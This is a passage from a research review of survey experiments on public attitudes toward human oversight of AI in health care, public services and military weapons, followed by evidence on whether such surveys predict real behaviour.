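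Three quite different warnings had almost the same effect. People may care equally about all three problems, or they may react this way to any alarming paragraph about a government programme. A version warning that human officials can also be opaque and hard to challenge would have helped separate these explanations. The experiment also never added a human reviewer to the AI, so it cannot show how much of the lost control a reviewer would restore.

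### Patients, doctors and accuracy

Experiments on health care have found that people put a higher value on human involvement. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,000 Americans to imagine that an AI would diagnose their rash from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair. Having a clinician present raised a visit's chance of being chosen by 18.4 percentage points. Having an AI that was better than a specialist, rather than one that was worse than a general practitioner, raised it by 32.5 points. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator, raised it by 11.1 points, as did certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious medical centre. Certification by the local hospital raised it by 7.8 points.

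In a Singapore survey, accuracy ranked near the bottom of the attributes that shaped people's choices between hospital AI systems. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, asked 596 people to choose among three systems at a time, adapting the Danish survey by Ploug and colleagues. They measured each attribute's relative importance as the gap between its most and least popular levels, as a share of the total for all attributes. Whether the doctor or the AI system bore responsibility accounted for 31.5 per cent, whether anyone could explain the AI's suggestions for 27.7 per cent, testing for discrimination for 15.9 per cent, and the quality of the AI's suggestions for only about 9 per cent.

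The difference may come from the range of accuracy tested, as in the Danish survey. The least accurate AI in the Singapore study was as good as a doctor, whereas the least accurate in the American study was worse than a general practitioner. In the American study, moving from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist had an effect of 0.134 (0.325 − 0.191), less than the 0.184 for a clinician. If the researchers had left out the least accurate AI, the clinician would have had the largest effect. Both studies fit the idea that people insist on an AI that at least matches an ordinary doctor, and after that care more about having a human involved than about further accuracy.

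Accuracy again had the largest effect in a German study that also included an AI worse than doctors. In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,030 people from a probability-based panel between December 2023 and February 2024. Each person rated one hospital AI for diagnosis and one for planning treatment. The effects on support for the diagnostic AI, measured on a seven-point scale, were as follows.

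| Change in the AI | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Decides by itself instead of working with doctors who decide | −0.41 |
| Doubles costs over ten years instead of leaving them unchanged | −0.47 |
| Is wrong more often than doctors instead of equally often | −0.78 |
| Is wrong less often than doctors instead of equally often | +0.70 |
| Is neither traceable for doctors nor monitored, instead of both | −0.86 |

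Halving the costs made no significant difference, so people objected to a more expensive AI without rewarding a cheaper one.

Kühne and colleagues conclude that autonomy plays a comparatively minor role, because it explains at most 1.3 per cent of the variation in answers while reliability explains up to 10.5 per cent. This eightfold difference exaggerates the gap, because explained variation grows roughly with the square of an effect. Going from the lowest to the highest level of reliability changed answers by 1.48 points on the scale, about three and a half times the effect of autonomy.

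The study's transparency attribute also covered part of oversight, since it combined whether doctors could trace the AI's reasoning with whether anyone monitored it. Taking the decision away from doctors and removing both monitoring and traceability would lower support by 0.41 + 0.86 = 1.27 points, nearly as much as the effect of reliability. It is impossible to tell from the experiment how much of the 0.86 came from monitoring.

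### How the doctor uses the AI

Most of these studies treat human involvement as present or absent, but Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*, varied how much a doctor relied on AI. The AI was either a general-purpose language model or one described as medical. In mid-2025 they asked 2,790 people in China to imagine seeing a family doctor about a persistent headache. Each person read one version of the scenario and rated their willingness to continue with the doctor from 1 to 7. The average was 5.94 when the doctor used no AI.

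| How the doctor uses the AI | General-purpose model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| It organises information and the doctor decides | 5.24 | 5.58 |
| It makes suggestions and the doctor checks them | 5.19 | 5.38 |
| The doctor follows its plan completely | 4.16 | 4.66 |

Willingness fell only slightly when the AI made suggestions and the doctor checked them. When the doctor did not check them, it fell by 1.03 points with the general-purpose model and 0.72 with the medical model. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that people value the check itself. However, the question was about the doctor, so respondents may have been marking down a doctor who seemed to have stopped thinking rather than rejecting the AI.

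The drop from 5.94 to 5.24 is harder to interpret. It suggests that people dislike even clerical use of AI, but the doctor in the version without AI promised to rely only on personal experience and manual review, which may sound unusually conscientious. The medical model's advantage at the lowest level of use is also uncertain, because that model highlighted abnormal results while the general-purpose model only organised records. The respondents were young (30 on average) and well educated, because the researchers recruited them through online notices that people passed on to others.

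Whether a doctor forms a view before or after consulting the AI also matters. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany, mostly with employees studying part-time, in which people imagined four visits to an eye doctor. In one experiment with 489 people, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features in the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In open answers, several participants said they would rather the doctor form a view before consulting the AI.

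The researchers tested that idea on another 570 people. When the doctor looked at the images and the AI's diagnosis together, trust averaged 4.87. When the doctor made a diagnosis before looking at the AI's, trust averaged 5.35, no longer significantly below the 5.54 for an AI that only highlighted features. Trust without any AI averaged 5.17, so AI did not lower trust as long as people could see that the doctor made an independent diagnosis.

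The doctor who judged first also told the patient the result before consulting the AI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of judging first from the effect of being open with the patient. Still, it suggests that researchers should say what a reviewer does before seeing the AI's answer. In the invented ambulance study, "a supervisor must approve each piece of the AI's work" means that the supervisor sees the AI's choice before judging, which is the arrangement the German participants trusted least.

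### Oversight effects on a common scale

The forced-choice studies share an outcome, so the next table compares them and adds the effect of accuracy from each.

| Use of AI | Change in human involvement | Effect | Effect of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visas | Human share of the decision from none to 75% | 0.04 | 0.18 for 80% to 99% correct |
| Parking permits | Human share of the decision from none to 75% | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.11 to 0.15 for 80% to 99% correct |
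| Bail | A judge instead of an algorithm | 0.04 | 0.011 per point off the crime rate |
| Loans | A bank manager instead of an algorithm | 0.02 | 0.043 per point off the default rate |
| Skin rash | A clinician present instead of absent | 0.18 | 0.33 from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist |

The figures for bail and loans are half the published gaps of 7.6 and 4.3 percentage points, because the published comparisons always paired a human with an algorithm. If the computer had drawn the two sides independently, half the pairs would have had two humans or two algorithms, and the gaps would have been half as large.

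The hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues had an effect of 0.27 on this scale for a human decision compared with an AI deciding alone. Participants valued a human decision as much as a reduction of about 19 percentage points in wrongful rejections, whereas those in the visa study valued a mostly human decision as much as a gain of about four points in accuracy. The hiring study measured errors among qualified applicants and the visa study among all decisions, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

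The other studies do not fit into the table. Kühne and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Schaffernak and colleagues all used seven-point scales, but they asked about support for a system, willingness to stay with a doctor and trust in a decision, so a point on one scale does not equal a point on another. Dividing each effect by the spread of answers would give them a common unit but would still mix three different questions. The Singapore percentages are shares of a total, so adding another attribute to the survey would shrink them all. Wuttke and colleagues measured attitudes to the government, not to an AI system.

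### Why human involvement counts for more in some studies

Differences in what researchers meant by human involvement seem to explain the differences in results more than anything else does. The permit study varied a percentage, which doesn't show whether the administrator could overrule the algorithm. A clinician in the room can answer questions and examine the rash, as well as check the AI. Making the doctor responsible gives patients someone to hold to account, even if the doctor never checks anything. Comparing a judge with an algorithm involves no oversight, since each decides alone. Someone could consistently want a doctor to be responsible for a diagnosis and not mind whether a judge or an algorithm with the same track record decides on bail.

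The studies also differed in who was affected by the decision. Human oversight had large effects when respondents imagined being the patient or the job applicant, and small effects when they judged visas or bail, which mostly concern other people. However, comparisons within studies do not support the idea that people want oversight mainly for themselves. British respondents might well apply for a parking permit themselves, yet human involvement mattered no more for parking permits than for visas. In the German hospital study, people who rated their own health as worse than average were less critical of an AI that decided by itself, although they were presumably more likely to need treatment.

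Ratings and forced choices mostly gave similar results, as in the earlier experiments on candidates. Bansak and Paulson found the same pattern in both. Bracic and colleagues did too, except that an AI as good as a general practitioner raised trust more than a clinician's presence did, while the two had almost equal effects on choice. In the permit study, human involvement affected ratings of fairness even less than it affected choices.

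What people are asked to rate affects the results more than the format does. In the first German eye-doctor experiment, an AI that suggested a diagnosis lowered trust by 0.37 points compared with one that only highlighted features. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice fell by 0.20, which was not significant. Schaffernak and colleagues point out that every story ended with a worrying finding, so people may have preferred to follow the advice to be safe, even if they trusted the doctor less.

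### Stakes and domains

Most of these studies compared uses of AI that differ in more than their stakes. For example, people preferred a human more strongly for bail than for loans, and jail is arguably worse than a refused loan. But courts are public, banks are private, and the two tasks used different performance measures. Visas and parking permits also differ in who applies, who decides and how politically charged the subject is. Wuttke and colleagues found similar effects for tax, welfare and bail, as did Kühne and colleagues for diagnosis and treatment. This suggests that the findings are not peculiar to one setting, but it does not show that stakes are unimportant, because the researchers did not choose settings that differ only in stakes.

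Schaffernak and colleagues chose their four eye-clinic stories to reflect different stakes, from a routine screening to an emergency with a detached retina. They warn that the stories also differ in symptoms, tests and the invasiveness of the treatment, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of stakes. Participants rated the follow-up visit for glaucoma least favourably, but the effects of the type and timing of AI support did not vary detectably between stories. Bracic and colleagues described only one condition, which was moderately risky, and Jiang and colleagues described only a headache.

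Only Toh and colleagues varied severity as an attribute within one design. Their systems handled either minor illnesses alone or both minor and severe ones, and severity accounted for about 11 per cent of relative importance, slightly more than quality. The contrast was mild because both systems handled minor illnesses. The percentages average over both levels of severity, so they cannot show whether people cared more about the doctor's responsibility when illnesses were severe.

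Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between regulatory proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. People chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, and the gap was similar in all three areas. They preferred government to industry control in policing and warfare but had no clear preference in the workplace. This might be because the stakes are higher in policing and warfare, or because governments run police forces and armies while companies run most workplaces.

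## Results for military uses of AI

In surveys about war, people object most to a weapon that finds and attacks targets with no human involved. Yet many Americans prefer this weapon to one with a human pilot once they learn that it is less likely to hit civilians by mistake. Most studies have changed at least two of the weapon's features together, so it is less clear whether people object to the lack of human oversight, the use of lethal force or the lack of any further step between the AI's output and the harm.

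### Six uses in nine countries

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three uses were non-lethal and three were lethal. In each set, AI supported a decision in one use, made suggestions that a person accepted or rejected in another (a "human in the loop"), and acted autonomously in the third.

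| What the AI does | Category | UK | US | China | Average of nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Non-lethal, decision support | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | Non-lethal, human in the loop | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Non-lethal, autonomous | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
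| Identifies possible targets for future air strikes | Lethal, decision support | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
| Suggests ways to attack during combat | Lethal, human in the loop | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units with no human involved | Lethal, autonomous | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

The autonomous lethal system received the lowest rating in every country. Moving from a human in the loop to autonomy lowered the average rating by 0.42 for lethal uses but only 0.06 for non-lethal ones, and the drop was larger for lethal uses in all nine countries. In Italy, Spain, Taiwan and China, people rated the autonomous non-lethal use slightly higher than the one with a human in the loop.

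Jungherr and colleagues conclude that the public accepts military AI with conditions. They give the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but it is 4. The mistake hardly affects the conclusion, because 53 of the 54 national averages are above 4. The exception is the British rating of 3.89 for the autonomous lethal system.

The averages probably overstate support because they leave out people who gave no rating. Respondents could choose "cannot assess", and 28.5 per cent of the French sample did so for all six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent of the Chinese sample. People who objected to lethal autonomy on principle and people who saw fewer benefits in AI were more likely to give no ratings at all.

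### Why the grid is not a factorial experiment

The survey did not randomly assign lethality or autonomy. Every respondent rated the same six uses, one for each cell of a two-by-three grid of these factors. The difference in ratings between two cells therefore reflects everything that distinguishes the two uses. For example, a system that recommends evacuation routes saves lives, while one that jams communications does not obviously do so.

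The wording of the oversight levels also differs between the rows. Only the lethal autonomous system was described as working "without human intervention". The jamming drones were described as controlled by an AI, and respondents could easily imagine an officer watching. This difference in wording alone may explain why autonomy mattered more for lethal uses.

Other details probably raised the lethal system's ratings. It is a defensive system that destroys "enemy units", which sounds less objectionable than a weapon that hunts people. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that this is a more conservative test than one using the offensive weapons at the centre of the debate. The study describes no other autonomous lethal weapon, so it is impossible to tell how much the word "defence" raised the ratings.

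Lethality also differs from stakes, because a lethal use kills people when the AI works correctly, while the stakes depend on what happens when it fails. A non-lethal AI that recommends evacuation routes has very high stakes if a wrong route could send a convoy into an ambush. An AI that wrongly identifies an abandoned warehouse as a target for a future air strike may only waste a bomb. The survey can show that people distinguish between AI that helps to kill and AI that doesn't, but not that they want more oversight when errors are worse.

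### Agreeing with a rule and rating a weapon

Respondents also rated their agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The British average was 6.13 out of 7 and the Spanish average was 6.09. Yet the Spanish respondents gave the weapon that destroys enemy units without human intervention an average rating of 4.87. Some may have pictured it shooting down missiles or destroying empty vehicles. Others may have endorsed the rule because it sounds responsible, then relaxed it when they read about a specific system. If so, polling people only on the rule will overstate opposition to the weapon.

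General attitudes to AI explained more of the differences between people's ratings than objections to lethal autonomy did. Jungherr and colleagues combined the six ratings into one score and fitted a regression. Each extra point of belief in AI's benefits, also on a seven-point scale, went with 0.45 points more support, and each extra point of hawkishness (readiness to use military force) with 0.17. Objecting to lethal autonomy on principle did not predict the combined score. It did predict lower ratings of the autonomous lethal system, but belief in AI's benefits was a stronger predictor of those ratings too.

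People who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive, by 0.10 for each additional point of perceived risk, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own country to have it because its enemies will. A simpler explanation is that some respondents choose high numbers whatever the question. That would also explain why people who objected to lethal autonomy gave slightly higher ratings to the non-lethal uses. The researchers removed people who gave the same answer to every question in a grid and also showed other signs of carelessness, but this would not catch people who only tend to choose high numbers.

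### Choosing between two drones

Randomised experiments on military AI are smaller but can show what changes people's minds. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested three common objections to autonomous weapons: they make mistakes, nobody is responsible when they do, and death by machine violates human dignity. These objections matter in law as well as in ethics. The Martens Clause in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions prohibits methods of warfare that offend the public conscience, and campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite opinion polls as evidence of that conscience.

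In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group, in Nigeria. The commander wanted to attack a suspected training camp in a village and had two drones. A human pilot chose the target for one of them and a computer program chose it for the other. Respondents said which drone the commander should use. They fell at random into five groups of about 200:

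- **Control:** no information about mistakes.
- **Equal risk:** both drones are equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents.
- **Equal risk with responsibility:** the same, plus a statement that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians.
- **Unequal risk:** the remote-controlled drone is somewhat more likely to make this mistake.
- **Highly unequal risk:** the remote-controlled drone is much more likely to make it.

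In the control group, 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when the risks were equal and rose another tenfold when it was somewhat safer, but hardly rose further when it was much safer. Applying the published odds ratios in turn to the 7 per cent gives shares of about 13, 61 and 66 per cent for these three groups. These shares are rough because the ratios adjust for respondents' characteristics.

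If random assignment made the experimental groups alike, as it should, respondents seem to have divided into three camps. About one in eight would choose the autonomous drone even without a safety advantage. Around half prefer a human pilot but would accept the autonomous drone if it made modestly fewer mistakes. About a third want a human pilot even when the autonomous drone is much safer. The third camp is the best evidence in these studies of an objection that better technology would not remove, although some of its members may have doubted the figures.

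The preference for a pilot at equal risk looks far stronger than the slight preference for a human judge in the American bail experiment, partly because of the formats. The judges and algorithms also had different error and crime rates, which gave respondents other reasons to choose. The two drones in the equal-risk group differed only in who picked the target, so even a faint preference for a human was enough to determine the answer.

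### What people assume about an autonomous weapon

The control group's answers reflect both a dislike of autonomy and a belief that autonomous weapons make more mistakes. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka measured that belief by asking another 300 Americans to estimate the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents. The estimates averaged about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. The word "autonomous" therefore changed what people believed about accuracy as well as control, which is a failure of information equivalence.

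Telling people that the risks were equal should have removed that gap, but it raised support for the autonomous drone by only about six percentage points. So most people who chose the pilot in the control group either had another reason or did not believe the risks were equal. In the survey of 300, people who estimated roughly equal risks for both drones still tended to choose the pilot.

The sentence about accountable officers had no significant effect. However, it applied whichever drone the commander used, so it gave respondents a reason to switch only if they thought nobody would otherwise answer for the autonomous drone. In a further survey of 1,037 people, 57 per cent thought it harder to establish legal accountability for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than others to choose it. Responsibility mattered far more in the Singapore hospital survey,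 perhaps because whether a doctor or an AI system is responsible is a sharper difference than whether a sentence about officers is included.

The evidence on dignity is weaker because Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka did not vary it. A month later they asked 836 of the same people whether terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether a machine that executes prisoners would violate their dignity more seriously than a human would. People who scored higher on these questions were somewhat less willing to choose the autonomous drone. The second question is nearly the same as the choice between the drones, so the answers were almost certain to be correlated with that choice.

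### Other countries and other enemies

American support for autonomous weapons depends on how researchers describe them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, includes a 2015 experiment in which 61 per cent of Americans supported autonomous weapons that protected American soldiers and worked better than the alternatives. Support was 41 per cent when the weapons were for attack and worked no better than the alternatives. The two descriptions differ in both purpose and effectiveness, so the 20-point gap does not show how much each matters on its own.

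The Boko Haram story may also have raised support, because people may tolerate more when the targets are terrorists. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore repeated the test of risk in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in *Mind over Metal*, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about targeting mistakes had similar effects in all four countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague's summary of the results, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* The type of enemy had no significant effect, and support was highest in China.

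The Chinese result matches the nine-country survey, in which ratings of military AI were also highest in China. The similar response to risk is more useful because it suggests that the American findings about accuracy are not limited to Americans. The non-significant effect of the enemy's identity is less conclusive. The experiment varied how often the weapon hits the wrong people and whom it is used against, but not whether a human controls it, so it adds little about oversight.

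Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied the level of autonomy in three experiments with a representative American sample. They measured support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed the drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians. Moving from full human control to full machine control had little effect on people's trust that the system would work reliably, but it reduced interpersonal trust and led people to blame the operator less.

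The result for reliability seems to contradict the estimates of 55 and 37 per cent for the two drones. This may be because the 300 people who gave those estimates considered both drones at once, which invites comparison, as it seemed to in the experiments by Nussberger and colleagues. People who judge a single system may have no strong view about how often it fails.

The findings on blame show that people hold an operator less responsible when the machine does more. This does not mean they find the system more acceptable, since they could excuse the operator because they blame the generals who bought the weapon.

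### What senior officers trust

Only one of these studies, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026), varied a weapon's purpose, autonomy, accuracy and civilian toll independently, and it surveyed military officers rather than the general public. In October 2023, Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment with senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer imagined a large war in which the army adopts a new AI technology, read nine profiles with nine attributes each, and rated their trust in each profile on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

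| Change in the profile | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Purpose: strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Purpose: strikes to protection | +0.05 |
| Precision: moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Control: shared between human and machine to fully autonomous | −0.09 |
| Civilian deaths: lowest to highest level | −0.31 |
| Contribution to the mission: medium to high | +0.05 |
| Regulation: none to international | +0.09 |

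Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, but their levels also covered by far the widest range. The lowest level was 0 to 2 deaths, and one officer wrote of profiles that could cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties.

Full autonomy reduced trust even though the profiles stated the system's precision and its toll on civilians. With this information, the officers had less need than the Americans who chose between drones to guess how accurate an autonomous system would be. The officers also trusted manual systems less than systems that share control with a person, perhaps because an AI that a person must operate manually offers little advantage.

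Lushenko reports that full autonomy lowered trust by 0.12 when the AI carried out strikes, and he interprets this as an interaction between autonomy and purpose. But strikes and shared control were his reference levels, so the figure seems to be the effect of autonomy within strikes alone. The average effect over all purposes was 0.09, so the effect for the other purposes must have been about 0.08. The interaction is therefore about 0.04, which is small given that the study's average ratings have margins of error of about 0.03 or more. The officers clearly disliked autonomous strikes, but these figures are weak evidence that they minded autonomy more in strikes than elsewhere.

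The officers' ratings are also poor evidence of what the public would accept. The officers have decades of service and may soon command the systems they rated. Lushenko defined trust as expecting a technology to perform reliably, but an officer can expect a weapon to perform reliably and still think it is wrong to use it. The officers did answer consistently when Lushenko showed them the same profile before and after the nine tasks. Their two answers agreed 87 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 77 per cent in the eight forced-choice studies that Clayton and colleagues repeated.

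A conjoint experiment on weapons in general found a similar order of priorities among the American public. The experiment, by Herzog with Allison and Sukin and reported in Herzog's *Too Brutal for War* (2026), varied a strike's expected civilian casualties, its effectiveness and the type of weapon. Casualties mattered most and effectiveness also mattered, but people relied heavily on the type of weapon as well. If people judge autonomous weapons by type in this way, some will object to them however accurate they are, much as the third camp in the drone experiment did.

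### Distance from harm

Military uses of AI range from ordering spare parts and reading satellite images to selecting targets and launching missiles, so they differ widely in how many steps separate the AI from harm. None of these studies varied only the number of steps, but two comparisons come close.

In the nine-country survey, respondents rated an AI that finds enemy supply routes in satellite images and an AI that identifies possible targets for future air strikes. Both systems analyse information, and people decide later whether to attack. The target-finding system sounds one step closer to a strike, and its average rating was 0.22 points lower. The gap was 0.41 in Britain and Germany but only 0.02 in Taiwan. Only the second description mentions strikes, so the gap may reflect that word as much as the number of steps before an attack.

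The gap between strikes and intelligence collection in the officers' conjoint experiment is better evidence, because the computer randomized purpose separately from autonomy, precision and civilian deaths. Officers trusted an AI for intelligence collection 0.07 more than one for strikes, a smaller effect than that of maximum precision. But every profile stated how many civilians would die, which may have shrunk the effect of distance, as the stakes sentence could in the ambulance table. Lushenko acknowledges that stating the deaths also produces odd profiles, such as a communications relay that kills hundreds of people.

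The officers trusted AI about equally on the ground, in the air and in space, but these settings differ in location, not in the number of causal steps between the AI's output and the harm. Zwald and colleagues found that operators attract less blame as machines do more. That finding concerns how close the operator is to the harm. A highly autonomous weapon puts the operator further from the killing and the AI's output closer to it.

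### A design that would separate the features

A researcher could isolate the effect of distance by keeping the AI's task, the enemy and the attack the same and changing only what happens between the AI's output and the attack. The invented profiles below all describe an army that uses AI to watch roads for enemy vehicles.

| Attribute | Level | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from harm | Far | The AI marks enemy vehicles on a map. Planners send the map to an air base, and pilots attack the marked vehicles. |
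| | Middle | The AI sends the positions of enemy vehicles to pilots, who attack them. |
| | Near | The AI sends the positions of enemy vehicles to missiles, which launch at once. |
| Human oversight | None | Nobody checks the AI's work. |
| | Before use | An officer must approve each target before any attack. |
| Stakes | Low | If the AI is wrong, the attack could destroy an abandoned truck. |
| | High | If the AI is wrong, the attack could kill civilians. |
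| Errors before anyone checks | Few | The AI is wrong about 2 targets in 100. |
| | Many | The AI is wrong about 10 targets in 100. |

These levels make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 profiles. A correct attack has the same result in every profile, so lethality stays constant while the consequences of an error vary. The error rate limits what respondents can assume about the accuracy of an unsupervised system. Unlike the nine-country survey, the design can also include a missile that needs an officer's approval and a map that nobody checks.

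The main difficulty is that readers may assume a pilot would refuse to bomb a school bus, which would add some oversight to the far and middle levels even when nobody officially checks the AI. A pretest should measure how likely participants think it is that someone would stop a mistake before the attack. If their answers differ much between the middle and near levels when nobody checks, the researcher could replace the pilots with drones that take off on the AI's signal, and make the near level a missile already in the air.

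The main test would be whether approval matters more when the AI's output leads straight to an attack. The nine-country survey suggests how large such an interaction might be, since autonomy lowered ratings by 0.36 points more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. Suppose 1,000 people each rate eight profiles on a seven-point scale and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.7, which is typical of the American and British samples. Each combination of distance and oversight gets about 1,333 ratings. If the ratings are independent, the interaction between distance and oversight has a standard error of

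1.7 × √(4/1,333) ≈ 0.09.

An interaction of 0.36 would be nearly four standard errors from zero, so the survey would almost certainly detect it.

Testing whether that interaction depends on the stakes is harder. For example, people might want a missile launch to require an officer's approval only when civilians could die. The test requires comparing eight groups of about 667 ratings each, which doubles the standard error to about 0.19. Matching the precision of the main test would take about 4,000 respondents.

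## Whether stated acceptability predicts behaviour and holds elsewhere

A survey can be wrong about how many people will do something and still correctly measure what influences them. Suppose 70 per cent of respondents to the invented ambulance survey say they would let a supervised AI handle their own call, and 50 per cent say they would let an unsupervised one. When the service introduces the two systems, 45 per cent of callers accept the supervised AI and 25 per cent accept the unsupervised one. The survey overstated acceptance of each by 25 percentage points, but it correctly measured the 20-point effect of supervision. A manager could use it to decide whether supervision is worth the money, but would hire too few call handlers if they used it to predict how many callers will refuse the AI.

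Conduct is a poor test of a moral judgment. Someone who thinks it wrong to let an unchecked AI send ambulances will still call the emergency number when a parent collapses, and the call doesn't prove that they misreported their opinion. Sociologists designed factorial surveys to study how people form judgments and only later used them to predict behaviour, as Forster and Neugebauer (2024) point out in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*. Acts that express a judgment, such as votes, complaints or replies to public consultations, are a fairer test of it. Most importantly, the survey should identify the features of an AI use that would change such acts. The share of people who approve also matters when a regulator wants to know whether most people object, but surveys often get shares wrong.

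### Votes on Swiss citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant and voted in secret. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used these votes to test how well the survey formats discussed earlier predict real behaviour. In 2014 they asked 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities to judge invented applicants described by the attributes on the leaflets. Each respondent saw one of five survey designs.

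In the real votes, origin had by far the largest effect. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the chance of rejection by about 3 points, and the effects of sex and age were close to zero. The next table compares the 21 effects in each survey design with those in the votes. The last column gives the correlation between the rejection rates that each survey predicts for the real applicants and the rates predicted from the votes.

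| Design | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Pairs in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 |
| Pairs of vignettes | 3 | 15 | 0.49 |
| Single profile in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 0.44 |
| Forced choice, university students and staff | 7 | 28 | 0.23 |

The average gaps make the weaker designs look better than they were. Four of the 21 real effects were about 17 points and most of the others were near zero, so a survey that found no effects would have been off by only 3 or 4 points on average. The single vignette did no better and detected no significant penalty for any origin, while the paired table reproduced the penalty almost exactly.

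The single vignette looked most like the leaflet, so resemblance to the real task did not help. Hainmueller and colleagues think that respondents' attention mattered. Among people who read single vignettes, 72 per cent accepted every applicant, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw paired tables, and respondents who accept everyone pull all the effects towards zero. Even the best design underestimated the overall rejection rate, predicting that voters would reject 21 per cent of the real applicants when they had rejected 37 per cent.

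The university sample matched the voters least well, showing no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. Its members may have answered honestly but disagreed with the voters, in which case the mismatch came from the choice of sample. Several experiments on AI have relied on students and may have the same problem.

The survey results agreed with the votes even though more than ten years separated them and people may hide their views on origin. But a referendum in which voters receive a leaflet is already close to a vignette experiment. By contrast, residents would hear about an ambulance service's AI from a headline, a neighbour or a bad night in the emergency department, and no survey table covers all of that.

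### German employers and the applicants they invited

Forster and Neugebauer found much poorer agreement between what employers said they would do and what they did. In 2022 they sent 3,002 invented applications to German firms that were advertising apprenticeships, and recorded which ones led to an invitation. Eight weeks later they sent the same employers a survey. The 480 who completed it each read eight similar applications, with a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate, and said whom they would invite.

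| | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a Turkish name instead of a German one | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Effect of some college without a degree, compared with an upper-secondary certificate alone | +2.8 points (not significant) | −5.0 points |
| Share of applicants invited | 54% | 59% |

Both effects differed significantly between the two experiments. The survey came close on the overall share, the reverse of the Swiss result, but this may be luck because the survey's applicants had a wider range of grades. The penalty for a Turkish name did not appear among employers who scored low on a scale of socially desirable answering, those who took longer over the profiles, or those who said they took surveys seriously. This suggests that filtering respondents may not correct a survey's results.

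Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, objected that the two experiments were far from identical. The real applicants all had middling grades and parents in skilled work, while the survey varied both and added applicants with a lower school certificate. An attribute's effect depends on the mix of the other attributes, and only 8 per cent of the survey profiles (310 of 3,840) matched the mix in the field. The names, photographs and cover letters also differed. The surveyed employers knew researchers were studying them, and many had recently invited an applicant who then turned them down.

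In their reply, *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, Forster and Neugebauer (2025) argue that some of these differences are inherent in the methods. Survey respondents know they are being surveyed, and sending employers the same applicants twice would have revealed the first experiment. Adding controls for names and photographs changed none of the main effects. They also say that an exact match on grades was impossible because their applicants in the field competed with real ones they could not observe.

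These data cannot settle the dispute about grades. If half of the 310 matching profiles had Turkish names, the penalty estimated from these profiles would have a standard error of about 6 points, so a true penalty of 7 points could easily go unnoticed. Pickett's explanation is also plausible. Employers may reject weak applicants and invite strong ones whatever their names, and discriminate only among middling applicants, the group that all the real applications fell into.

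Pickett treats respondents' knowledge that they are being watched as a flaw in the comparison, but a researcher who wants to predict conduct from a survey faces this problem every time. On this point, Forster and Neugebauer have the better argument.

### A misdirected email and a request for data

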